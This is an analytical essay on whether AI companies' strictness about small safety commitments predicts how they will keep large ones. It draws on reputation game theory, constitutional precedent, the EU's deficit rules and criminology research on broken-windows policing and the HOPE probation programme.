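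The comparison between a cost of 5 and a cost of 50 also assumes that the company would lose the same amount by breaking the rule in either case. But engineers who shrug at a late report might resign over a dangerous release. NASA, likewise, was strict about wiring faults while it tolerated falling foam. So if a company breaks a rule that its staff consider pointless, that is weak evidence about whether it would break rules they believe in. Outsiders learn more when a company breaks an easy rule whose purpose it accepts.

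### When temptation outgrows trust

Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to a company in each period, through easier recruitment, say, and friendlier regulators. The company discounts the future by a factor of 0.9, which means that it values 10 in the next period as much as 9 now. If a breach destroys trust for good, the company forfeits

$$10\,(0.9+0.9^2+0.9^3+\dots)=\frac{10\times 0.9}{1-0.9}=90.$$

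Now suppose the company would gain 5 by breaking its rule in the first case, and that the gain doubles each time, to 10, 20, 40, 80 and then 160. A company that only compares each gain with 90 will comply in the first five cases and break the rule in the sixth, and its earlier compliance will have given outsiders no warning.

Matters get worse if everyone can foresee the sixth case. Outsiders then know that the company will break the rule in that case, so they have no reason to trust it in that period. Since they will withdraw their trust anyway, the company gains nothing by complying in the fifth case, where a breach is worth 80. Outsiders can foresee this too, so they withdraw their trust one period earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier case, so cooperation fails from the first case, as it did for the chain store.

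More trusting outsiders, who withdraw their trust only after they see a breach, would not help much. If the company plans to break the rule next time, complying now gains it only one more period of trust, worth 9. That is less than the temptation in every case except the first. A company that thinks ahead would therefore comply once and then stop.

Patience helps less than one might expect. With a discount factor of 0.99, a breach forfeits 990, eleven times as much as before, but the doubling temptation exceeds that by the ninth case. Impatience can do a lot of damage. In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary chain that cares little enough about the future gives in to the first rival. Milgrom and Roberts likewise found that a reputation is worth more to a firm that expects to use it for longer. An AI company that expects the race to end in two years with one winner has little use for a good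 reputation after that.

Cooperation unravels this way only if outsiders can foresee when the company will break its promise, and in practice they rarely can. They don't know which model will make the temptation irresistible, and they can't rule out that the company is truly committed. As in the chain-store game, that doubt can keep cooperation going for a while. Trust may also become more valuable as models improve, for instance if governments buy powerful systems only from developers they trust. The doubling temptation is only an illustration, and nobody has measured either the temptation or the value of trust for an AI company.

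### Starting small

If the temptation in the example levelled off at 80, the company would never find a breach worthwhile, and the early cases would be the start of lasting cooperation. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) studies a partnership where this can happen. Two partners who don't know whether they can trust each other jointly choose how much is at stake, and either can betray the other at any moment. In the best outcomes, they generally start small and let the stakes grow. Untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at first.

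Low stakes limit the damage a bad partner can do at the beginning. The prospect of higher stakes also gives an impatient partner a reason to behave, because betrayal would forfeit the more profitable part of the relationship. In the doubling example, the temptation grew while the value of trust stayed at 10 per period, whereas Watson's partners have more to gain from each other as the stakes rise.

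Watson's partners can also set the pace, which the people overseeing an AI company mostly cannot. Competition and technical progress determine how soon the next model arrives, even if no one has learned enough from the previous one. Partners also lose some of the benefit if they can keep renegotiating the terms. In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) found that partners should still be expected to start small when their agreement has to survive a strict test of renegotiation. But the quick exposure of bad partners is a result from his later paper, in which partners can commit to the terms. AI companies revise their frameworks often, so they are closer to the partners who renegotiate.

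The first stake can be too small. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had people play two-round prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. If both players cooperated in a round, each earned three times the stake, and if both betrayed, each earned the stake. A lone betrayer earned four times the stake and the other player earned nothing. A computer divided a fixed total stake between the two rounds. Pairs earned most when about a third of the total was in the first round. With less than that, players risked so little by cooperating in the first round that their partners learned nothing about them.

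In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) then let the players divide the stakes themselves. The players moved towards roughly the same split and cooperated more than when the computer had imposed it. Perhaps choosing a sensible split signalled good intentions, though the researchers left the explanation open. If the result carries over to companies, a costly test that a developer chooses to take would reveal more than the same test required by law. A release-day report would be a poor test in either case, because it costs a company far less than a third of what it would give up by holding back a leading model.

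Small cases are also more informative if they resemble the large one. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, describe how American buyers place trial orders with unfamiliar foreign suppliers before they commit to a large project. The closer the trial order is to the product the buyer eventually wants, the more the buyer learns. By the same logic, outsiders can learn more about whether a company could stop a major release by watching it stop a minor one than by watching it publish reports on time.

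In most of these models a disappointed partner can walk away, but the public can't walk away from an AI company. *One Step at a Time* (2020) studied a closer case, in which players stayed in fixed groups and could not quit. Raising the stakes step by step still helped them coordinate when the stakes were high. But the experiment tested coordination, where people want to contribute as long as everyone else does. Cooperation is harder to get from a company that is tempted to break its promise even when others keep theirs.

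### Promises backed by sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which punishment supports the promise. Two developers compete for a large prize over many rounds. In each round, each developer acts either safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is free and makes it $s$ times as fast. If an unsafe developer wins, there is a probability $p_r$ that a disaster makes it lose everything.

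When unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the model has three zones. If the risk of disaster is below about 33 percent, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group, and they choose it. Above about 78 percent, they choose safety without outside pressure. In between, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but each developer is tempted to be unsafe. Punishing all unsafe conduct helps in this middle zone, but in the low-risk zone it suppresses risks worth taking, and a regulator may not know which zone the race is in.

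The researchers therefore let developers promise each other to act safely, and only those who promised and then cheated were punished. The other developer or an outside institution punished cheats by slowing them down. Developers copied whichever strategies were doing well. When the risk was low, most ended up taking risks openly without promising anything. In the lower part of the middle zone, most promised, complied and punished cheats. Cheats could survive when punishment was inefficient, for example when it slowed the punisher as much as the cheat.

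The promise works partly because it is conditional. If the other side refuses to promise, those who made the promise act unsafely too, so a developer gains little by refusing. Karnofsky suggested a similar escape clause.

The model supports enforcing promises that companies have actually made. It gives much less support to the idea that enforcement in small cases will carry over to large ones, because the developers make one promise for the whole race and the temptation to break it does not grow. A disaster in the model also wipes out only the gains of the developer who took the risk and harms nobody else, which is why a 30 percent chance of disaster can count as acceptable. A real company has no direct way to slow down a competitor that breaks its word. Han and colleagues suggest damaging that competitor's public reputation instead, which again raises the question of what outsiders can see.

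### Which small cases count

Keeping a small promise is good evidence that a large one will be kept if the same people decide both, outsiders can see what they did, keeping the small one required a real sacrifice, and breaking the large one would not gain them more than being trusted is worth to them. AI companies only partly meet these conditions.

In the chain-store models, one chain with fixed motives makes every decision. In an AI company, a safety team may decide when to publish a routine report, but the chief executive and the board would decide whether to hold back a leading model. A perfect record of punctual reports is then evidence about the safety team rather than the people who would make the larger decision. The board may also change before the large case arises, and Kydland and Prescott's problem is that later officials need not care what earlier ones wanted people to believe.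 Even the same directors may act differently under more financial pressure.

Some rules are easier for outsiders to check than others. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on their promises to the US government. They did particularly badly on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average score there was 23 percent, and ten companies scored zero. The study calls for commitments that the public can verify. Without them, a company can build a good reputation by following the rules that outsiders can check while neglecting the rest.

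A company that postpones a modest but profitable product by two weeks because its safety tests are late has probably given better evidence that it will keep a large promise than one that has published twenty reports on time. Outsiders should look most closely at cases like this, where the model is harmless but following the rules still costs the company money.

The hardest condition to meet is that a company's temptation to break its promises must not outgrow the trust it has built, since good conduct on small models doesn't limit what it could earn from a powerful one. Overseers can still increase what the company would lose by breaking a promise. A fine set as a share of revenue would grow as the company earned more, but SB 53 caps fines at a fixed amount.

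## What do constitutions and treaties show about early precedents?

A precedent can survive a change of directors, unlike a reputation. AI companies have had only a few years to set precedents, but constitutional lawyers have argued about theirs for more than two centuries. In their most famous case, Marbury v. Madison, a court claimed a large power when almost nothing depended on using it.

### A power claimed in a minor case

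In March 1801, in the last days of his presidency, John Adams appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace in Washington. Adams signed the commission and his Secretary of State, John Marshall, sealed it, but nobody delivered it before Thomas Jefferson took office, and Jefferson's government refused to. Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order the new Secretary of State, James Madison, to hand it over. Madison did not appear in court, apparently because he thought the Court could not compel him, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Marbury v. Madison* (2020).

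Marshall now had to decide the case as Chief Justice, a position he already had when he sealed the commission while still serving as Secretary of State. If he ordered Madison to deliver the commission, Madison might ignore him, and if he sided with Madison, the Court would look weak. Marshall held that Marbury had a right to the commission and that Madison was breaking the law by withholding it. But Marbury had sued directly in the Supreme Court under a 1789 statute, and Marshall held that the Constitution did not let Congress give the Court that kind of case. The Court therefore treated that part of the statute as void and dismissed the suit. This left Madison with no order to disobey, but Marshall had put on record that courts may refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the Constitution, a power now called judicial review.

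A week later the justices faced a more dangerous case. Jefferson's allies in Congress had abolished a set of new courts, putting sixteen judges out of office. Charles Lee, who had also been Marbury's lawyer, argued that the Constitution protected those judges. Oxford University Press' *Stuart v. Laird* explains that the Court ruled against his client without deciding whether Congress could abolish the courts. Lee had also objected that Supreme Court justices had no right to sit as circuit judges, complaining that the practice "crept in unawares, without consideration and without opposition", according to the case record in OpenJurist's *Stuart v. Laird*. The Court replied that "practice and acquiescence" since 1789 had settled that question.

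### How the power grew

In roughly the usual account of *Marbury*, the Court announced its power to declare laws unconstitutional in 1803, then waited to use it until the Court was strong enough. If that account is right, the case looks like a clear success for acting early. According to the National Archives' *Marbury v. Madison (1803)*, the Court declared no other law unconstitutional until the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, which threw out a ban on slavery in some federal territories.

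Whittington (2009), in *Judicial Review of Congress Before the Civil War*, calls this story wrong. He read thousands of opinions and found 62 cases between 1789 and 1861 in which the Supreme Court considered whether a federal statute was constitutional. The Court struck down or narrowed the statute in about twenty of them (32 percent). Older lists are shorter mainly because they omit cases in which the Court refused to apply a statute to particular facts but otherwise left it in force. One case on his list, about pensions for wounded veterans, dates from 1794, nine years before *Marbury*.

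Even on this count, the Court used the power sparingly. Before the 1820s it heard less than one such case a year, and over the whole period it upheld the statute about two-thirds of the time. Most of the statutes it limited had little political importance, and Whittington finds that it never seriously obstructed a major policy that an active majority wanted. But the Court kept ruling on constitutional challenges when litigants raised them, and this routine seems to have done more to establish judicial review than Marshall's manoeuvre did. The equivalent for an AI company would be to check every release against its rules and record the decision, even if it nearly always approves the release.

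Historians also dispute how much *Marbury* mattered at the time. Klarman's *How Great Were the "Great" Marshall Court Decisions* (2001) questions the importance of the case's announcement of judicial review. Whittington and Rinderle's *Making a Mountain Out of a Molehill* (2012) counted later citations and found that nineteenth-century courts cited the case fairly often, but mostly for other points of law. Only 8 percent of the Supreme Court's citations up to 1902 concerned judicial review, compared with 43 percent after 1958. That year, the Court quoted Marshall to insist that Arkansas officials resisting school desegregation had to obey. A precedent may therefore matter little for a century and a half before a court relies on it, and the justices of 1803 could hardly have predicted which of their rulings would be used this way.

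Decades of practice on minor statutes also did not prepare the Court to use its power well. *Dred Scott* is among the most infamous decisions in American law. In 1861, nearly sixty years after *Marbury*, the Court was still avoiding orders that it could not enforce. It held that Ohio's governor had a duty to hand over a man whom Kentucky had charged with helping a slave escape, but that the federal government could not force the governor to do so.

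### When silence counts as consent

The same process can also loosen a rule. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result but wrote that a president could acquire a power the Constitution does not clearly grant through a "systematic, unbroken, executive practice, long pursued to the knowledge of the Congress" and never questioned. He called such a practice a "gloss" on the president's powers, and lawyers now call this kind of argument historical gloss.

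Frankfurter set a high bar for treating past practice as precedent. In a 1915 case about public land, the Court had relied on 252 presidential orders issued over eighty years. Frankfurter found three seizures comparable to Truman's, all from 1941, and concluded that they lacked the "long-continued acquiescence of Congress" (quoted in Bradley and Siegel 2020).

The Court applied the idea more generously in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014). The Constitution lets the president fill vacancies without the Senate's approval while the Senate is in recess. Presidents had long used this power during breaks within a session, not only between sessions, and to fill posts that were already vacant when the break began. Five justices accepted both practices, largely because they were so old. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that this was an "adverse-possession theory of executive authority", referring to the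 rule that someone who openly occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner. President Obama still lost, because he had made his appointments during a three-day break. The Court had found no earlier appointment during a break of under ten days within a session, and this lack of precedent helped it rule against him.

Bradley and Morrison (2012), in *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers*, doubt that Congress would reliably object if a president took its powers. Passing a law is difficult, a president can veto it, and individual members gain little from defending Congress. Many are more loyal to a president of their own party than to Congress. Two arguments for giving legal weight to Congress's silence about a presidential practice assume that it would object. Some lawyers treat silence as a sign that Congress agrees the practice is legal. Others treat it as a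 waiver, so that officials who have come to rely on the practice may continue.

But objections can stop a practice from becoming law. Starting in the 1930s, Congress wrote hundreds of provisions that let it cancel decisions by the executive without passing a new law. Eleven presidents said at some point that this was unconstitutional. When the Supreme Court struck down one such provision in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, it noted those objections and gave the long practice little weight.

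### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to regain some control over the use of force. A president who sends troops into "hostilities" without Congress's approval must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress authorises the operation. Congress did not define "hostilities".

American forces began bombing Libya on March 19, 2011, without a vote in Congress. On April 1 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the president could order such limited operations himself. It cited earlier operations that Congress had not authorised, including Haiti in 1994 and Yugoslavia in 1999, as evidence that Congress and the president shared this understanding. Bradley and Morrison examined how Congress had reacted and found that it had openly contested both operations. After the Haiti operation,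 it passed a resolution saying that President Clinton should have sought its approval first, and Clinton signed it. A bill to authorise the bombing of Yugoslavia failed in the House on a 213–213 tie.

The 60 days ran out in May. By then NATO had taken command, but American aircraft were still refuelling other planes and American drones still firing missiles. The administration could have stopped, asked Congress for more time, or argued that the 60-day limit was unconstitutional. Instead it accepted the limit and said that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". *An Overview of Harold Koh's Testimony on the WPR* (Chesney, 2011) reports that Koh, the State Department's chief lawyer, told a Senate committee that the word was an "ambiguous term of art". He pointed to the operation's limited mission, the low risk to American troops, the low risk of escalation and the limited kind of force.

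This is pure reinterpretation, since no word of the rule changed and nobody had to admit an exception or set a date on which it would end. The reading was also strained, because it made "hostilities" cover less than "armed conflict". The House committee that drafted the resolution had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it considered "hostilities" somewhat broader. Yet in *Questions for the Record Submitted to Legal Adviser Harold Hongju Koh* (Koh, 2011), the administration agreed that American forces were in an "armed conflict" for the purposes of international law.

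Some people with the standing to object did so. Charlie Savage of the *New York Times* reported that Obama had overruled lawyers at the Justice and Defense Departments, as emptywheel's *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar’s-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing* recounts. In June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, but on the same day it rejected a bill to restrict the money for it, so a later lawyer could cite either vote.

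In *Libya and War Powers* (2011), Koh told the committee that the administration's position was "carefully limited to the facts". In late 2025, however, the Trump administration told Congress that its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs were not "hostilities" either, partly because the people on the boats could not endanger American forces. The two operations had little else in common. Koh had listed his four features to limit the exception, but in doing so he had also shown later lawyers which facts to look for.

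### France, Germany and the 3 percent limit

The rule in the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact was much harder to reinterpret, because it set a numerical limit. Under the pact, which governments adopted in 1997 to support the new euro, a country should keep its budget deficit below 3 percent of its GDP. If it did not, the European Commission would recommend a series of increasingly firm steps, and a country using the euro could eventually be fined. But each step took effect only if a large majority of finance ministers approved it in the EU's Council.

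By 2003 Germany and France, the two largest economies in the euro, were both over the limit and set to miss a 2004 deadline. The Commission proposed giving each another year, along with binding instructions that would bring them one step closer to a fine. On November 25, 2003, the proposals failed to win enough votes. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. The ministers then adopted a text that put both procedures on hold and set slightly easier targets. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain voted against it.

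The Commission took the Council to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2004. The judges annulled the text because ministers could not suspend the procedure or rewrite the targets in a way the rules did not provide for. They did not overturn the failure to reach a majority, since ministers were free to vote no, so the exception ministers had made by not acting remained in place. The Commission then decided that no further steps were necessary for the time being.

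In 2005 the governments revised the pact. They kept the 3 percent limit but added more circumstances that could excuse a breach and allowed longer deadlines. Previously, a country could claim a severe downturn more or less automatically only if its economy shrank by at least 2 percent in a year. Afterward, any fall in annual output or a long period of very weak growth could be enough.

The later record is poor. The ifo Institute, a German economic research centre, counted 165 cases between 1999 and 2015 in which an EU country's deficit exceeded 3 percent. A recession excused 51 of them, which left 114 violations. France had the most, with 11. The fines show what the EU was prepared to punish:

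| Year | Country | Conduct | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Spain | The region of Valencia misreported its deficit | €18.9 million |
| 2016 | Spain and Portugal | Neither did enough to correct an excessive deficit | None |
| 2018 | Austria | The state of Salzburg misreported its debt | €26.8 million |

Spain could have been fined roughly €2 billion in 2016. When governments rewrote the EU's deficit rules again in 2024, no country had ever paid a fine for the deficit itself. This fits the legal scholar Daryl Levinson's argument, quoted by Bradley and Morrison, that courts and politicians follow a constitution's text when little is at stake and abandon it for more flexible arguments when the political consequences are serious. If he is right, strictness about paperwork is weak evidence of how a rule will be enforced when the stakes are high.

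In 2011 the euro governments tried to fix the voting problem by letting some penalties that the Commission recommended take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted to stop them. But the Commission still had to be willing to propose a penalty, and in 2016 it recommended that Spain and Portugal pay nothing.

The timing suggests that the first big exception, in November 2003, does not explain all the breaches of the deficit limit. Corrected figures published in 2004 showed that Greece had already been over the limit in the year on which its entry to the euro depended. Compliance depended heavily on the economy and did not steadily get worse after the exception. Germany balanced its budget by 2007, and although 24 of the 27 member states were under the deficit procedure in 2011, after the financial crisis, none was by the middle of 2019.

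### When one exception leads to another

A series of exceptions doesn't show that the first one caused the rest. The same pressure may have produced all of them, in which case refusing the first would only have delayed the trouble. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh asked how one decision could make a later one more likely, even if the people who supported the first would oppose the second. He identified several ways, which apply to some of these cases better than others.

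The first step can make the next one easier. In Volokh's example, a city installs street cameras for a modest purpose. Once it has paid for them, using them for broader surveillance costs little. Legal arguments work similarly. Koh's team had to develop its reading of "hostilities" under pressure and defend it before the Senate, but later lawyers could start from the finished version.

The first step can also change who has power over the next. When ministers voted on the euro deficits, every country over the limit had a reason to be lenient towards the others, so as more countries broke the limit, fewer ministers had an interest in strict enforcement. Similarly, if most large AI developers have skipped a safety report, few of them may want a regulator to pursue the next one that does.

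Demands for equal treatment produce another kind of slippery slope. A finance minister might prefer that everyone obey the limit but still think that if France and Germany are excused, a small country should be too. Volokh points out that some people would rather have no rule than one that exempts a favoured few. An exception for a powerful actor is therefore especially dangerous, even if it does little direct harm.

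Decisions can also change what people think is right. Those with no strong view may assume that what the authorities allow is acceptable. People who would resist a large change often ignore a small one because it doesn't seem worth a fight. NASA came to accept damaged O-rings in a similar way.

These mechanisms can also push towards strictness. Volokh describes how a law that many people break can create pressure for harsher enforcement, because tolerating the violations makes the law look foolish. The euro governments' 2011 reform is arguably an example. Anyone who worries about slippery slopes should therefore also worry that rigidly enforcing a poor safety rule will lead to more poor rules.

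A departure from the rules sets the weakest precedent when everyone can see that it is an exception. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, the EU activated an escape clause that it had added to the Stability and Growth Pact in 2011, which let every member state temporarily depart from the normal budget requirements. This was a far larger departure than the one in 2003, but it had a stated reason and applied to everyone. It ended after 2023, and in July 2024 the Council opened deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. The governments had relaxed parts of the rules by then, so the old standard did not fully return, but nobody could plausibly argue that the pandemic had made large deficits normal.

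### How far the comparison goes

All of these cases are famous, so they can show how a precedent might work but not how often early laxity leads to later failure. Lawyers remember *Marbury* because later judges found it useful, and economists remember November 2003 because the euro later ran into trouble. Nobody has collected all the small exceptions that people granted and forgot. The nearest thing here is Whittington's list of 62 cases, which supports a much less dramatic story than *Marbury* alone. *Chadha* and *Youngstown* also show that a practice can begin, or even continue for years, without becoming law.

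Courts also have to explain their decisions. If a judge excuses one party, the next party can test whether the stated reason applies to it, and the losing side's lawyer will look for mistakes. When an AI company decides that a model falls outside one of its rules, it may publish one sentence or nothing, and usually nobody has the job of arguing the other side. This makes the company's decision weaker as a formal precedent, but it may shape the company's habits just as strongly, because nobody has stated a limit that later decisions would have to respect.

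Finally, constitutions are hard to change. Amending the American one normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so people who want a different rule have a strong reason to reinterpret the existing one. Governments took well over a year to revise the euro's deficit rules. An AI company can rewrite its safety framework at a board meeting, so it has less need to stretch the meaning of its rules. That is an advantage if it announces the revision. But a long line of strict decisions also protects the rule less, because the board can discard those decisions along with the text.

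Laws such as SB 53 make AI companies' situation more like the constitutional cases, because a company cannot rewrite a statute. If California's Attorney General does nothing about the first disputes under SB 53, other developers may treat that inaction as approval. The office might instead lack the time or any political reward for acting, which are reasons Bradley and Morrison give for inaction by Congress. The Attorney General could prevent that interpretation with little effort by stating in writing that a decision not to sue is not a decision that the company complied.

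## Does punishing small violations prevent large ones?

Criminologists have come closest to measuring whether strictness about small violations prevents large ones, though their evidence concerns litter, street crime and drug tests. Nobody can rerun the euro's first decade with stricter finance ministers, but police forces and courts can enforce minor rules strictly in some places and not in others, and criminologists have often compared the results.

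### Broken windows

*Broken Windows* (Wilson and Kelling, 1982), an article in *The Atlantic*, is the best-known version of the idea. It argued that an unrepaired broken window "is a signal that no one cares", so people break more windows. Disorder such as litter and public drunkenness then frightens residents, who spend less time on the street and stop keeping an eye on each other, which makes it easier for serious criminals to operate. On this account, the damage comes from the lack of response, so repairing the window might do as much good as arresting whoever broke it.

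Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, tested the first step in this chain in the Dutch city of Groningen. In one experiment, they attached flyers to the handlebars of bicycles in an alley that had no bins and a sign prohibiting graffiti, then watched from out of sight. 33 percent of cyclists dropped the flyer when the walls were clean, and 69 percent did when the walls were covered in graffiti. The other experiments followed the same plan, with 93 to 154 people in each comparison.

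| Violation that people saw or heard | What they could then do | Without the violation | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti in an alley | Drop a flyer | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence against police orders | Walk through a forbidden gap | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping carts left in a garage | Drop a flyer | 30% | 58% |
| Illegal fireworks | Drop a flyer | 52% | 80% |
| Graffiti on a mailbox | Steal an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 27% |
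| Litter around a mailbox | Steal an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 25% |

In most of these experiments, people who noticed that others had broken one rule went on to break a different one. Keizer and colleagues think that seeing a broken rule weakens people's wish to behave properly, so laziness or greed has more influence on what they do. If the same happens in companies, engineers who see managers ignore a publication rule might also take testing rules less seriously.

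The theft results are the most relevant here, but also the weakest. On a standard two-sided test, the result for litter around the mailbox has a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance, although the paper gives 0.047. The thieves also gained only €5. Marc Keuschnigg and Tobias Wolbring varied how much people could gain in similar field experiments, and reported in 2015 that disorder affected behaviour only when the stakes were low, which counts against the idea that small violations lead to large ones.

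In later experiments, reported in *The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order*, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2013) found that people behaved best when they saw signs of someone putting a violation right, even better than when everything had been in order from the start. So a company that openly corrects a breach may strengthen its rules, though avoiding the breach would have been safer.

### Policing disorder

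New York made the theory famous. Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024) report in *Disorder policing to reduce crime* that the city's police raised the rate of arrests for minor offences by about 55 percent between 1993 and 2013, while violent crime fell by about 72 percent. But the city also changed much else about its policing during those years, and the economy improved.

Harcourt and Ludwig (2006), in *Broken Windows*, found that the New York police precincts with the most intensive enforcement in the 1990s were also those where crime had risen most during the crack epidemic of the 1980s. Crime tends to fall most where it previously rose most, whatever the police do, a pattern statisticians call mean reversion. Harcourt and Ludwig therefore judged the case for the city's policy "not proven".

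They also drew on a federal housing experiment with about 4,600 poor families from disorderly, high-crime public housing. The government randomly offered some of them vouchers to move to more orderly neighbourhoods. On balance, moving did not reduce the families' offending. The new neighbourhoods were also richer, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of disorder, but the simple theory still predicts that offending would have fallen.

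The best evidence on what police can do about disorder comes from Braga and colleagues, who combined 54 tests, mostly in American cities. In 35 of them, police worked with residents and other agencies to solve problems at particular places, for example by making landlords clean up neglected buildings. In the other 19, police relied on arrests, summonses and stops for minor offences. Where police used problem-solving, crime fell by about 25 percent relative to comparison areas. (The paper gives 33 percent, because its formula measures how much worse the comparison areas did.) Where they used aggressive enforcement, crime fell by an estimated 9 percent, with a margin of error that runs from a 23 percent fall to an 8 percent rise.

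Aggressive enforcement may do some good, but these studies can't show that it does. Part of the gap between the two approaches also comes from where the programmes ran. Most of the problem-solving programmes ran at small crime hot spots, where policing generally achieves more, but few of the aggressive ones did. In larger areas the gap was much smaller, with estimated falls in crime of about 15 percent for problem-solving and 9 percent for aggressive enforcement.

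Cleaning up a neighborhood can reduce violence without punishing anyone. In a Philadelphia trial that Braga and colleagues describe, researchers randomly chose vacant lots for crews to clear of rubbish and mow. Shootings fell by 9 percent compared with lots that the crews left alone. The result supports Wilson and Kelling's belief that disorder matters, but not the crackdowns that others carried out in their name.

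### Hawaii's probation experiment

Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, kept receiving requests to send people to prison after long strings of probation violations. He asked what had happened after the earlier violations. Usually the person had received a warning. Probation officers had no time to report every failed drug test, and the courts could not have heard all the cases.

*Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) explains why high violation rates sustain themselves. Suppose a court can hear 50 cases a month. If probationers commit 50 violations that month, each one leads to a hearing. If they commit 500, only one in ten does, and probationers who notice this have less reason to obey. This is a good argument for early strictness that doesn't depend on habits or reputation, because enforcers can most easily respond to every violation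 while there are few of them.

Alm's programme, Hawaii Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), began in 2004 with 35 people. It expanded gradually to about 1,500 over four years so that the court never fell behind. A judge first warned probationers that every violation would have consequences. They then faced random drug tests, about six a month at the start, and anyone who failed or missed one usually spent a few days in jail. Further violations brought longer stays. Officers reported violations on a two-page form, most hearings took place within 72 hours, and the average hearing lasted about seven minutes. HOPE required drug treatment only for people who kept failing.

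In October 2007, researchers randomly assigned 330 probationers to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation, and followed them for a year. Bulman's *Hawaii HOPE* reports that the HOPE group failed 13 percent of their drug tests on average, compared with 46 percent for the ordinary probation group, and missed 9 percent of their appointments, compared with 23 percent. They were also less than half as likely to be arrested again. Dozens of similar programmes soon started across the United States.

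The federal government then paid for a larger trial, with 1,504 people in four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) reports the results. The trials had different follow-up periods, so HOPE is best compared with ordinary probation within each trial.

| Outcome | Hawaii, HOPE | Hawaii, ordinary | Four counties, HOPE | Four counties, ordinary |
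|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 21% | 47% | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% | 25% | 22% |

In the four counties, HOPE's strict enforcement improved compliance with some minor rules, but there was no sign that it made probationers commit fewer crimes. Thirty percent of HOPE's probationers missed a visit to their officer, compared with 44 percent of the others, and fewer failed to pay their fees and fines. About the same share of each group was convicted of a new crime (28 percent in HOPE and 26 percent of the others). According to CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website that rates such programmes, HOPE's probationers had more new convictions on average.

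### Why the results differed

Civil Beat's *Hawaii Probation Program Is Often Copied, But Does It Work* (2016) reported that Alm disputed the new findings. The final report on the four counties, *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation With Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (2018), rated their implementation as good to excellent, which makes it harder to defend HOPE by arguing that other courts ran it less well. Hawken and Kleiman had warned of that risk, since Hawaii's probation officers were unusually well trained and the programme needed judges, police, jails and clinics to act together at short notice.

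Perhaps HOPE did well in Honolulu because ordinary probation there was so lax. A court that already responds to most violations has less to gain from responding to all of them. For this reason, the researchers stressed that local practice matters. But differences in local practice can't easily explain all the results, since ordinary probation varied among the four counties and HOPE didn't reduce reoffending in any of them.

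The Hawaii effect also looks smaller over a longer period. After 76 months, HOPE's probationers averaged 0.91 new charges and the comparison group 1.12, a difference of about 19 percent, according to the National Institute of Justice's *HOPEful Approach*. The later trial deserves more weight than the Hawaii trial because it covered four court systems and three times as many people. A separate trial in Delaware found no clear reduction in arrests either. HOPE probably helped in Honolulu, but other places shouldn't expect the same benefit.

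### Certainty and severity

"Strict enforcement" can mean detecting and answering every violation, or punishing each one harshly. Answering a violation means recording it, telling the person responsible and requiring something in return. That may be only an explanation or a repair, so an enforcer can answer every violation and still be lenient.

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of research and concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment, and that making long prison sentences even longer adds little. HOPE's experience fits this. Its judges at first gave jail terms of different lengths for similar violations, but their sentences became more alike after they learned that longer terms did not reduce drug use any further. By the time of the follow-up study *HOPE II*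 (2016), people with a good record could get a response other than jail for a minor violation.

*Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* adds that courts could respond quickly and mildly to violations without compromising public safety, because arrests were about the same under HOPE as under ordinary probation. The evidence therefore favours answering every violation over punishing each one harshly. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the sanction, because the Hawaii trial changed testing and punishment together, and frequent tests alone might have achieved part of the improvement.

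### Starting with a mild response

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems. She found that the long-lived arrangements, some of them centuries old, typically had active monitors and "graduated sanctions", which start small and rise if someone keeps breaking the rules. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught a villager on the common land at the wrong time might accept a little money or sake. A persistent offender could eventually lose access to the land or have to leave the village.

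A small first penalty won't deter anyone who stands to gain a lot, but it shows the offender that somebody is watching and reassures everyone else that others are obeying too. Ostrom also saw that a heavy fine for someone having a bad year could cause resentment and make them less willing to cooperate later. However, her evidence comes from comparing cases, so mild sanctions may help communities last, or communities that already get along may need only mild sanctions.

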